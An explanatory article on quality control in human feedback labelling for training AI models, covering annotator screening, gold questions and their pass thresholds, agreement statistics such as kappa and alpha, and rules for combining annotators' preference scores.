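# Quality control and consensus rules in human feedback labelling

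## What annotators do and why their work is checked

In human feedback labelling, people called annotators are paid to judge the output of AI models so that developers can train the models on their judgements. Some annotators are employees of outsourcing firms and others are freelancers on online platforms, so they often work through a vendor rather than directly for the company whose model they judge. A single dataset can involve thousands of annotators.

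Developers cannot watch annotators work, so they and their vendors check the answers. They include questions whose answers they already know, give the same item to several people and compare the results, have a second person review the work, and remove annotators whose scores fall too low. These checks catch much careless work, but they can also penalise an annotator who read everything closely and came to an unusual view.

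### The tasks

Annotation tasks take three common forms. A category label assigns an item to a class, such as true, false or unverifiable for a claim. A rating scores one item on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness. In a preference comparison, the annotator sees two or more responses to the same prompt and says which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes comparison as the usual practice, with ratings as a supplement. People can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Many interfaces also ask how much better the preferred response is, though developers often reduce the answer to a win or loss before training.

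Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. The developer then collects preference comparisons and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people would prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model. Developers usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Under this formula, a larger gap between the scores means a higher chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

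Lambert points out that the winning response in a comparison only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. This makes comparisons awkward to check, since there is often no answer key.

### Between developer and annotator

A developer that buys comparisons signs a contract with a vendor, and the two agree on written instructions, which can be very detailed. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The early weeks are for calibration, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of the data from those weeks.

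The vendor usually finds and pays the annotators. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the vendor set hourly rates of $28 to $90 based on education and country. Terms of employment also vary. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) contrasts Sama, an outsourcing firm that employed staff in Nairobi to work on Meta's systems, with the vendor Scale AI's platform Outlier, which pays independent contractors per task. She cites the Dutch research centre SOMO, which counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries.

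Annotators may not know whose model they are judging. Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) gives customer confidentiality as the reason for running its gig platform, Remotasks, under a separate name. The secrecy is imperfect. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, relaying Business Insider's reporting, describes instruction manuals for Google's chatbot Bard that anyone with the link could open, some still carrying Google's branding.

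Who sees an annotator's scores depends on how the work is arranged. On the crowdsourcing platform Toloka, the requester (the customer who commissions the tasks) sets a project's quality rules, while the platform runs a separate system against cheats. Toloka's *How to check Tolokers* calls this a "shared responsibility". A Sama worker told Arends that Meta's software recorded daily productivity, and even bathroom breaks, alongside Sama's attendance system. Developers publish little about these practices. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what they disclose, found nothing specific in Google's Gemini reports on how the company screened its labellers, how much preference data it collected or whether it filtered the data.

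### One comparison, step by step

NVIDIA's HelpSteer series of preference datasets provides one of the better public records of this work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, managed more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. That project's rules, with some steps from other projects, show what happens to a single comparison.

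The pair in this example comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of cases where annotators disagreed. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Response 1 is 356 words long and discusses factors to consider, while Response 2 says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference.

An annotator first has to qualify. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions and software work experience for code. The original HelpSteer project admitted only those who passed a training course and preliminary assignments. Other projects set a minimum score. *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, required candidates to match the choices of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs.

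Once admitted, the annotator works through a queue of tasks that may include gold questions, whose answers the requester has set beforehand. Toloka recommends that gold questions make up at least 1% of the total, and requesters can assign the annotator a skill level based on how many they answer correctly.

Several annotators judge the necklace question, and the number of annotators is called the overlap. Wang and colleagues asked for three to five, each working independently. Each annotator picked a score from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), excluding zero, and gave a reason in 10 to 50 words. They could search the web but not use a language model. They could also reject both responses as invalid, and a single such vote removed the pair.

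Suppose five annotators compare a long response with a short one and answer −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2, where negative numbers favour the long response. Toloka's majority-vote rule counts an answer as correct if at least three of five people choose it. If the rule is applied only to which response each annotator preferred, the two who preferred the short one lower their agreement scores, the share of their answers that match those of the others. Requesters can use these scores to decide who gets tasks and rewards.

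Reviewers then check the annotators' work. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in NVIDIA's series, Scale AI gave each annotation at least two human reviews on top of automated checks, and NVIDIA then ran its own check. In some projects a senior reviewer settles disagreements, a step known as adjudication.

An aggregation rule must then combine the answers into one label. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores closest to one another, here −2, −2 and −1, then averaged and rounded them. The average is −1.67, so the label is −2, which means Response 1 is better. This label does not show that two of the five annotators disagreed. A soft label, which keeps the distribution of answers, would have recorded the split as 60% to 40%.

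The team's rule was to exclude a pair from training if its three closest scores were more than two points apart. It took such a gap to mean that the pair was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. The team also trained the reward model without pairs whose average score rounded to zero. In the earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), 22% of samples ended at zero.

Finally, an annotator with a low enough score can be disqualified, which means being removed from the project or the platform. Toloka also lets requesters send a banned annotator's finished tasks to other people to redo, which costs more but keeps the suspect answers out of the final dataset.

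### Why requesters check

Paying per task gives dishonest annotators a reason to click without reading. The random or constant answers that result are called spam annotation, and they can make up most of the work a requester pays for. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, the researchers discarded the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers. They still had to pay all 41, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33, more than the $68.75 it would have cost to use local students.

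That was a small study, but large vendors have had the same trouble. Futurism, citing internal documents that Inc. obtained, reports that between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and GPT-generated text to a Scale AI programme for training Google's systems. Scale AI had meant to staff the programme with experts. Many of the spammers still got paid.

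Other bad answers come from annotators who are trying but misread a guideline or apply it to a case its writers did not foresee. Toloka therefore tells requesters to break the task into simpler parts, write clear instructions and design a clear interface before they test or filter anyone.

Vendors also have to check who is doing the work. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed as customers in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade annotator accounts, mostly for Outlier. Pay depends on where an account is registered, so European and North American accounts are worth buying or renting. One man in Kenya said he worked on a Canadian account and kept half the earnings.

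Much of this evidence is traders' own claims, and one seller took the reporters' $100 and never delivered an account. The trade still matters for quality control because the vendor cannot use an entry test passed by the registered owner to judge the person who now does the tasks, though that person may be competent. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary.

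Language models have added another problem, since crowdworkers can use them to write their answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers, and 44% reported seeing signs of language-model use in their data. That figure doesn't measure the share of answers affected. The respondents mostly identified language-model use by telltale style and unusually fast completion. A preference comparison may take only a click, which has no style to inspect, so the written reason that Wang and colleagues required gives a reviewer at least some text to examine.

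### Three causes of disagreement

These are good reasons to check, but disagreement alone does not show which problem, if any, a requester has found. The annotator who gave the short necklace answer a 2 may have clicked without reading, which is carelessness. He may have read both responses and wrongly believed that the long one contained a factual mistake, which is an error on a question that has an answer. Or he may think that someone who asks a casual question wants a short reply, which is a real difference of judgement or taste. In each case he gives the same rating, and it lowers his agreement score by the same amount.

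A requester should discard a careless answer and, if the habit persists, stop giving that person work. An honest error calls for a correction, and often for a better guideline. A difference of taste is information about what people want, which is what the requester set out to collect. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that better training and clearer instructions can reduce errors, but that genuine variation "cannot and should not be eliminated". *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses only two classes, noise (inattention and misunderstanding) and signal (differences of belief and experience). Two classes may be enough for cleaning a dataset, but they are too few for judging an annotator, since it makes little sense to treat someone who misread a guideline like someone who never opened it.

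*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) expresses similar distinctions as a formula. An observed label is Y = μ + β + ρ + σ, where μ is the item's true label, β is the error caused by the item's difficulty, ρ is the annotator's stable tendencies and σ is whatever varies from one occasion to the next. An annotator without medical knowledge who twice marks a true claim about vitamin D as false shows ρ. One who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true and later as false, through fatigue or distraction, shows σ. Carelessness can fall under either term, depending on whether it is habitual or occasional. For subjective tasks, the framework allows the true label itself to differ between annotators, so a mismatch is no longer evidence that anyone made an error.

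Taste appears to account for much of the disagreement in preference data. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets with several annotators per pair and found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of these pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Differences over length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. They attribute more than 75% of disagreements to factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt.

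The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because they rest on the researchers' reading of the pairs, and a random click on two responses of different length could easily be mistaken for a preference about length. Still, the finding is evidence against any rule that assumes the minority is wrong.

Whether a choice is an error or a matter of taste also depends on what the requester asked for. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* instructed annotators to follow their own opinions, whereas preference projects often supply an external rubric. Choosing the long necklace answer is a preference unless a rubric favours shorter answers, in which case it is a mistake. Many comparisons involve both possible errors and matters of taste. Wang and colleagues told annotators to penalise a response in the wrong language, which anyone can verify, but the same annotators also had to weigh qualities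 on which reasonable people differ.

Asking an annotator the same question twice can expose some carelessness, since a person who clicks at random will tend to give inconsistent answers. It cannot distinguish a consistent mistake from a consistent preference, because the annotator repeats the same answer in either case. To tell them apart, a requester needs the annotator's reasons. *VariErr NLI* (2024) collected explanations for this purpose in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and noted that the field still lacked both a theory and a workable procedure for distinguishing error from plausible variation.

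## Test questions with fixed answers

Reading every annotator's reasons takes time, so requesters often start with quicker checks: entry tests before the job, and attention checks and gold questions mixed into it. Someone has to write the answers to all of these in advance, and an annotator who disagrees with the answer key is marked wrong even where the key is mistaken or reflects its writer's personal taste.

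### Entry tests and attention checks

Entry tests are often short. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutoring systems, candidates had to get about 8 of 10 items right, and 24 of 33 recruits from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific passed. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model of that name, describes a longer process with four tests. In one, candidates graded and ranked answers across 31 questions and passed if they matched the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26. This is demanding, since someone who matches the team on 85% of such questions in the long run would pass only about half the time. According to *Decoding Alignment*, Meta's report does not make clear whether the tests applied to annotators who compared responses or only to those who wrote them.

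Test designers have to decide how many mistakes to allow. *CounterCount* (2026), a study of how AI models count things in images, required 87.5% accuracy over at least eight questions, which allows one mistake in eight. According to the paper, requiring a perfect score would have wrongly rejected about a fifth of otherwise excellent annotators. That figure is plausible, since someone who is right 97% of the time has about a 19% chance of making exactly one mistake in eight questions.

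Many requesters filter people by their record instead. For *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), Rothschild, Wang and colleagues interviewed 52 people who commission data work on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some filtered by approval rating, which reflects how other requesters judged a person's earlier work, and set minimums of 95%, 98% or 99%. Others required a minimum number of completed tasks, ranging from 50 to 1,000.

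An attention check should be much easier than an entry test, since anyone who reads the item should pass. One requester told Rothschild and colleagues about a multiple-choice question whose options included an instruction on which one to choose. Another had used checks so tricky that workers wrote back to call the requester an "evil genius". Failing a check that hard doesn't show that the person wasn't reading.

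### Who writes the key and how requesters hide it

A gold question looks like ordinary work, so it can test skill as well as attention. The 2026 version of *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, from the data-labelling company Appen, describes how a requester on its platform picks items from the real dataset, enters the correct answers and gives a reason for each.

Other projects use experts or software to write the answers. Khan, in *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, describes a system for three annotators who transcribe, translate and summarise calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Doctors, administrators and the most senior annotator supply the answers. Khan's team chose gold questions over comparing the annotators with one another because three people who mishear the same word will agree on the wrong answer. For *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026),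 a study of videos that present research papers, a language model drafted the key to an entry test on which candidates had to get 7 of 10 right. Two co-authors checked the model's answers for only three papers, so they would have missed any mistakes on the others.

The requester then hides the gold questions among the real ones. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* advises making them indistinguishable from the rest of the data, so that annotators behave the same way on both. In Khan's system, each batch of 30 recordings contains 3 gold items. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), which collected sentiment labels on comments about Bangladesh's July uprising, used a gold-question rate of 2%. Toloka, in documentation last updated in February 2023, calls 30% a good share but warns that more control tasks (its name for gold questions) can make labelling more expensive.

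Test questions get harder to hide as a job goes on, because annotators can remember them or share the answers. On Appen, each person sees a given test question only once, and the company recommends 50 to 100 test questions per job. Requesters can also turn on a setting that keeps the answer secret afterwards, so annotators never learn they were tested. This makes answers harder to share, but it means the questions can't be used to teach annotators. *WarBias* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes about displaced people and veterans, instead used an application that planted errors on some cards and explained the error as soon as an annotator missed it.

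### How a score becomes a pass or a fail

Gold accuracy is the share of an annotator's answers to gold questions that match the answer key. Platforms often count only recent answers, so old mistakes eventually stop counting. An example in Toloka's documentation, last updated in August 2023, uses the last 10 control answers and suspends a person from the project for 10 days if fewer than 75% are correct. An annotator therefore needs at least 8 correct answers. Toloka's July 2023 guide to control tasks also has milder examples. One removes people below 60% once they have given at least 3 control answers, and another removes those below 40% for 30 days.

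Such a rule can make the wrong decision by chance. If an annotator answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k correct answers out of n is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n. Suppose the pass mark is 8 out of 10. An annotator with a true accuracy of 85% has a 27.6% chance of getting exactly 8 right, a 34.7% chance of getting 9 and a 19.7% chance of getting 10. These add up to 82%, so this annotator fails 18% of the time. Someone who flips a coin on two-way questions passes 5.5% of the time.

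The same calculation for other settings gives these results:

| Gold answers counted | Correct answers needed | Annotator with 85% accuracy fails | Coin-flipper passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (40% or 60% cut) | 6% | 50% |
| 7 | 6 (75% cut) | 28% | 6% |
| 8 | 6 (75% cut) | 11% | 14% |
| 10 | 4 (40% cut) | 0.01% | 83% |
| 10 | 6 (60% cut) | 1% | 38% |
| 10 | 8 (75% cut) | 18% | 5.5% |
| 40 | 30 (75% cut) | 3% | 0.1% |

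In Toloka's August 2023 example, the text puts the first score at 7 control answers, but the code beside it requires more than 7. A 75% cutoff requires 6 correct answers out of either 7 or 8, so an annotator with 85% accuracy fails the first check 28% of the time under the rule in the text and 11% of the time under the rule in the code.

The good annotator's risk of failing grows over a long job. The chance of passing five separate windows of ten questions is 0.82^5, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance of failing at least once. The risk is higher under a moving window, because the platform recalculates the score after each new gold answer, which gives the annotator more chances to fall below the line. At 3 gold questions in every 30 tasks, an annotator reaches fifty after only 500 tasks.

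Repeated testing also catches coin-flippers, which weakens the case for a high cut. With a 60% cut, fewer than 1% of coin-flippers pass five windows of ten questions, and only about 5% of annotators with 85% accuracy fail along the way. The strict cut still has the advantage of catching most coin-flippers in the first window, before they have produced much data. It also removes more people who are trying but do poorly, such as someone with 70% accuracy, whom a 60% cut usually lets through. This gives requesters a reason to be strict if they are worried about mediocre work as well as spam.

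A longer window improves both columns of the table but requires more gold questions. Two-way comparisons are among the easiest tasks to pass by luck, because guessing succeeds less often when there are more options. With four options, a random guesser gets 8 of 10 questions right only about 0.04% of the time. Multi-part items can make accurate annotators fail, since on Appen an annotator who misses one part misses the whole test question. An annotator who gets each part of a three-part item right 95% of the time gets only 86% of whole items right. Appen therefore suggests testing fewer parts at a time and varying which ones.

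Requesters rarely explain why they chose a particular threshold. In the hotline project, the thresholds are 85% for transcription and 90% for translation and for extracting facts, and Khan calls them "educated guesses". The team records each change to a threshold and does not apply new thresholds to old scores.

### When the key is wrong

The arithmetic so far assumes that the key is always right. Suppose that 10% of the fixed answers to two-way questions are wrong, and that the key's errors are independent of the annotator's. An annotator with 85% accuracy then matches the key with probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78, where the second term is the chance that the annotator and the key make the same mistake. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10, the annotator's chance of failing a window rises from 18% to 38%, and the chance of failing at least one of five windows rises to 91%. Even an annotator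 who never makes a mistake would fail 7% of windows.

Errors in an answer key may well be correlated. A requester who misunderstands one rule in the guideline will write a wrong answer for every item that depends on it. Annotators who understand the rule will be marked wrong on all of those items, while those who share the misunderstanding will pass, so the check removes some of the people it was supposed to keep.

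Annotators are often the first to notice a faulty test question. On Appen they can contest a question as unfair or incorrect, and the platform automatically pauses a job when too many people are missing and contesting its test questions. If the requester corrects or disables a faulty question, Appen updates the scores of everyone who missed it, and people it had shut out can resume work. This is a good arrangement, but it conflicts with the setting that hides the answers, because annotators can't contest a test question if they don't know it was one.

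Khan's team saves a fixed copy of the answer key when a gold item enters a batch, so a doctor who later edits the original does not change old scores. This protects annotators from a shifting standard, but it also means that correcting a mistake in the original does not fix the scores already based on it.

When many labellers miss a test question, its answer key may be wrong, or the question may just be hard. The requester has to look at the question to tell which.

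### An experiment with gold questions

Gold questions are harder to choose for preference comparisons because many pairs have no agreed answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, worked out which gold questions a company should choose if it pays a bonus for good results, then tried the idea on paid annotators.

The analysis begins with a principal-agent model, the standard economic account of someone who pays for work but can't see how hard the worker is trying. The annotator chooses how much effort, θ, to make. The company sees only the answers to n gold questions, uses them to estimate θ, and pays a fixed base wage, plus a bonus if the estimate passes a test. The annotator weighs the pay against the effort, and the company weighs the value of the data against what it pays.

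If annotators' effort were fixed, the uncertainty in the test's outcome would shrink exponentially as gold questions were added. But as the test gets more precise, annotators can reduce their effort to just above the passing level and still expect the bonus, and near that level the outcome stays uncertain. Liu and colleagues prove that, when the company wants to keep effort at its ideal level, the variance of the outcome can shrink no faster than about 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. If that rate held exactly for small numbers, going from 10 gold questions to 40 would cut the variance by about 60%. The proof assumes that annotators understand the contract and calculate their best response to it, which may be unrealistic for people doing tasks for a small fee.

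The researchers draw two practical rules from the theory. Gold questions should have answers that are close to certain, and they should look like ordinary questions. The reason for the first rule can be seen in one version of their model, where an annotator is fully attentive with probability θ and otherwise picks one of two answers at random. If a share q of attentive people would choose the key's answer, the chance of matching the key is θq + (1 − θ)/2. On a question with a certain answer (q = 1), an annotator who is attentive 70% of the time scores 85%, while one who always guesses scores 50%. When opinion is evenly split (q = 0.5), both score 50%, so the question does not measure effort.

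Liu and colleagues used a reward model to reduce the work of finding questions with near-certain answers, selecting the pairs for which its predicted preference was furthest from 50%. Among the 10% of pairs it was most confident about, the model matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on most of the six preference datasets they examined. They suggest using the model to draw up a shortlist and having experts make the final selection.

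The experiment ran on Prolific with 90 annotators, 45 in each arm. Each person saw nine pairs of responses to risky prompts and picked the safer response in each. Seven pairs were ordinary and two were gold questions. In one arm, the gold questions were real ones that the researchers had selected with the reward model. In the other, the same two prompts had an added instruction to select a particular response, so they were standard attention checks. Everyone received a base payment and could earn a bonus worth half as much by answering both gold questions correctly.

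Liu and colleagues then measured accuracy on the seven ordinary questions. In the arm with real gold questions, annotators who passed averaged 92.2% and those who failed averaged 81.1%, a gap of about 11 points. In the arm with instructed questions, the averages were 90.3% and 83.3%, a gap of 7 points. The researchers conclude that real gold questions are better at picking out good annotators.

The direction of the result makes sense, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the two gaps is only about 4 points, and the researchers report no significance test. If 10 of the 45 people in an arm had failed, for instance, their average would be based on 70 answers and have a standard error of nearly 5 points. The comparison is also of little use for judging incentives, because it groups people by whether they passed and does not show that either type of question made anyone try harder.

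At least one of the instructed questions told annotators to select a response with advice on harassing a former partner, although the task was to choose the safer response. An annotator who skimmed the prompt but judged the two responses carefully would have failed the question.

The researchers chose ordinary questions that also had fairly clear answers, because they needed to measure accuracy. The experiment therefore supports using gold questions to test effort on clear cases, but it does not show that people who pass them are better at judging pairs on which careful readers differ.

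### A fixed answer to a question of preference

When a requester writes a key for a preference comparison without a clear answer, the key records the requester's own view. Suppose that 60% of careful readers prefer the long answer to the question about gold and silver necklaces, and the requester makes that answer the key. The other 40% will fail the item. If a careful annotator has a 60% chance of matching the key on each of ten such items, the chance of getting at least 8 right is only 17%. This calculation treats the items as independent, but an annotator's taste carries over from one item to the next. If the preferred answer depends on length in all ten, people who like short answers will fail nearly all of them, and the requester will end up with annotators who like long ones.

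OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its comparisons lacked "unambiguous ground truth" and that low agreement made quality control harder for Scale AI, which supplied the labels. The researchers had given Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), early projects found that paid annotators' labels did not match what the researchers wanted, and later projects tried to fix this by training annotators and keeping in regular contact with them.

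*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) reports that annotators chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time (±2 points), and that researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). Using one researcher's choices on ordinary pairs as an answer key would therefore be risky. A colleague who matches those choices 73% of the time would have about a 53% chance of failing a ten-question test that requires 8 correct answers. Well-chosen gold questions would be clearer than ordinary pairs, but they would leave out the cases on which researchers disagree.

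Two years later OpenAI used agreement with its researchers to help choose its labellers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, describes how the company selected about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates ranked several model responses to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own. The researchers also measured agreement on which texts were sensitive, graded the candidates' own responses to delicate prompts, and asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. They used soft cut-offs of 75% for both kinds of agreement and made the final choice subjectively. This screening mattered a great deal because, to save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

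The contractors who passed the screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. So there is no sign that screening made the group more uniform, though this was not a controlled comparison. The unscreened group also ranked the models much as the screened one did, which suggests that screening did not distort the overall comparison between models. It could still have changed the answers on particular sensitive or contested items, where a candidate's disagreement with the researchers was most likely to show.

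The InstructGPT paper lists the researchers themselves among the people the model is aligned to, since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about borderline cases. Anthropic took a looser approach at around the same time, largely letting crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025).

Requesters can reasonably reply that they hire annotators to apply a guideline, not to vote on it. Google's search raters, for example, are hired to judge results by Google's criteria. In 2017, Boing Boing's *Google order its secretive "raters'" hours cut, so now they're going public*, summarising a report by Ars Technica, described entry exams on a 160-page rulebook, unpaid retraining and hidden "review tasks" with answers that Google had fixed. A rater who dislikes a rule still has to follow it, as a tax inspector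 does. If a company wants its model to refuse certain requests, it needs labels that reflect that policy consistently, and a gold question is a fair way to test whether an annotator can apply it.

The reply holds where the guideline decides the item and the annotator has had a chance to learn it, but not where the instructions ask for the annotator's own opinion or leave the point open. Appen's practice of attaching a reason to each key helps distinguish these cases. If the requester can explain the answer by pointing to a sentence in the instructions, a miss is an error, but if the reason is only that "this one reads better", the requester is testing whether the annotator shares their taste.

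Appen also lets a test question accept more than one answer, for example both "slightly positive" and "highly positive" for the mood of a tweet. This works on a scale because some answers are still clearly wrong. The necklace pair has only two answers, and if the guideline doesn't mention length, a fair key would have to accept both, so the pair would be useless as a gold question.

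## Measuring agreement and combining answers

When a requester can't write an answer key, the annotators' own answers can serve as one. The requester gives the same item to several people, measures how often they agree, and combines their answers into a single label. Each item then costs several times as much as it would with one annotator.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. With more than two annotators, researchers usually average it over all pairs. In the necklace example, three people preferred the long response and two preferred the short one. Of the ten possible pairs, three agree on the long response and one on the short response, so agreement on this item is 40%.

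An agreement score compares each person's answer with the majority answer, so it comes out higher than the rate at which two people agree. If five people all flip coins on a two-way question, any two of them agree half the time, but each person matches the majority 69% of the time because their own vote counts toward it. If everyone on such a job scores about 69%, the requester has no evidence that anyone read the questions.

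Percent agreement includes matches that occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, corrects for this with the formula κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the annotators labelled independently, each choosing each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

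Suppose two annotators each label 100 responses as A or B and agree on 80 of them. If both choose A half the time, p_e is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. If both choose A 90% of the time, p_e is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11.

| How often each chooses A | Both say A | Both say B | They differ | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
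| 50% | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | −0.11 |

The negative value makes more sense if A means "safe" and B means "unsafe". In the second row, each annotator flagged ten responses as unsafe, and they had none in common. Their 80% agreement doesn't help a requester find the unsafe responses.

Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same answers were shuffled at random among the items. Alpha allows any number of annotators and missing answers, which suits crowdsourcing, where few people label every item. It can also count small disagreements less than large ones. For numerical scores, the usual version squares the difference, so −2 against −1 counts as 1, while −2 against 2 counts as 16.

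Both statistics become unstable when one label is rare. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how natural language processing (NLP) papers describe their annotators. To test the survey method, pairs of researchers independently coded a small set of annotation tasks. They agreed on whether a paper reported the annotators' country of origin for 88.7% of 71 tasks, yet alpha was −0.05.

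Those figures fit a case in which both coders said "no" on 63 tasks and disagreed on the other 8. D_o is then 8/71, or 0.113. Of the 142 answers, 8 are "yes" and 134 are "no", so two answers drawn at random differ with probability 2 × (8/142) × (134/141) = 0.107. Alpha is 1 − 0.113/0.107, or about −0.05. If both coders had said "yes" instead of "no" on two of the 63 tasks, alpha would have been about 0.28. Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute the negative value to the scarcity of positive cases and warn against reading it as real disagreement.

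It is also hard to say how high a value should be. Landis and Koch proposed a widely used scale in 1977, in which a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", but they gave no evidence for the cut-offs. Social scientists commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

### How much people agree about preferences

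Preference data usually falls well short of those standards. OpenAI researchers who compared summaries in 2020 agreed with each other about 73% of the time, as did the contractors screened for InstructGPT in 2022. If each side of the comparison is chosen about half the time, that is a kappa of roughly 0.45.

An agreement rate of 73% can arise in two ways. Every pair might have a better response, which each annotator picks 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. Or everyone might agree on 46% of the pairs and be evenly divided on the rest, since 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73. The requester should train the annotators in the first case, but in the second nobody has made a mistake, and training would only teach the annotators to share one taste.

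Later datasets also contain a lot of disagreement. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, but these figures are not comparable with the agreement rates above, because a pair is more likely to show some divergence when more people judge it.

Recent work on more factual questions suggests how much agreement careful people can reach. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, coded how papers describe their human evaluations. After three weeks of training, their coders matched the lead researchers' consensus on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. In the survey by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, pairs of coders agreed 79% of the time across 26 categories, with an average alpha of 0.585. These coders were recording what a paper said, using detailed written definitions, so it would be surprising if annotators agreed much more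 often about which of two chatbot answers is better.

Many researchers don't report agreement. Mei and colleagues hand-coded 284 papers published in 2024 or 2025 and found an agreement figure in only 46% of them, and in 51% of those that reported using more than one annotator. Mei and colleagues add that a figure may be unnecessary where annotators settled their differences by discussion.

### Turning several answers into one label

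The rule for combining answers can matter as much as the answers. The five necklace scores were −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2, where negative numbers favour the long response:

| Rule | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on the preferred response | Response 1, by 3 to 2 | The long response wins |
| Majority vote on the exact score | None | No score has three votes |
| Average of all five, rounded | 0 (from −0.4) | Neither response wins |
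| Median | −1 | The long response wins narrowly |
| Average of the three closest, rounded | −2 (from −1.67) | The long response wins clearly |

A majority vote accepts an answer if the number of people who gave it reaches a set threshold. Toloka's *Majority vote* explains that the platform applies the rule only after everyone assigned to a task has answered. The company advises against setting the threshold below half the overlap, which is the number of people assigned to each task. It also advises against setting it equal to the overlap, which would limit the calculation to unanimous tasks. If a task contains several questions, people's answers must match on all of them. If no answer reaches the threshold, Toloka leaves the task out of the calculation and nobody loses points.

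Toloka also tells requesters not to use the rule for questions that have no correct answer, such as "Which image do you like best?" A preference comparison that asks for the annotator's own opinion has no correct answer either. Requesters can still use a majority vote to find out which response is more popular, but under Toloka's advice they should not use it to mark the minority's answers as incorrect.

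Averaging uses more information because it accounts for how strongly people feel, but it can produce a label that nobody chose. In the necklace example, all five annotators had a preference and the scale had no zero, yet their average rounds to zero. The median is less sensitive than the average to one extreme score.

Adjudication relies on people instead of a formula. A senior annotator may decide, a third annotator may break a tie, or the people who disagreed may hold a consensus meeting, where they must agree on an answer. For Kunilovskaya and colleagues' own test set, two people coded each task independently and discussed their differences, and a third person decided whatever they could not settle.

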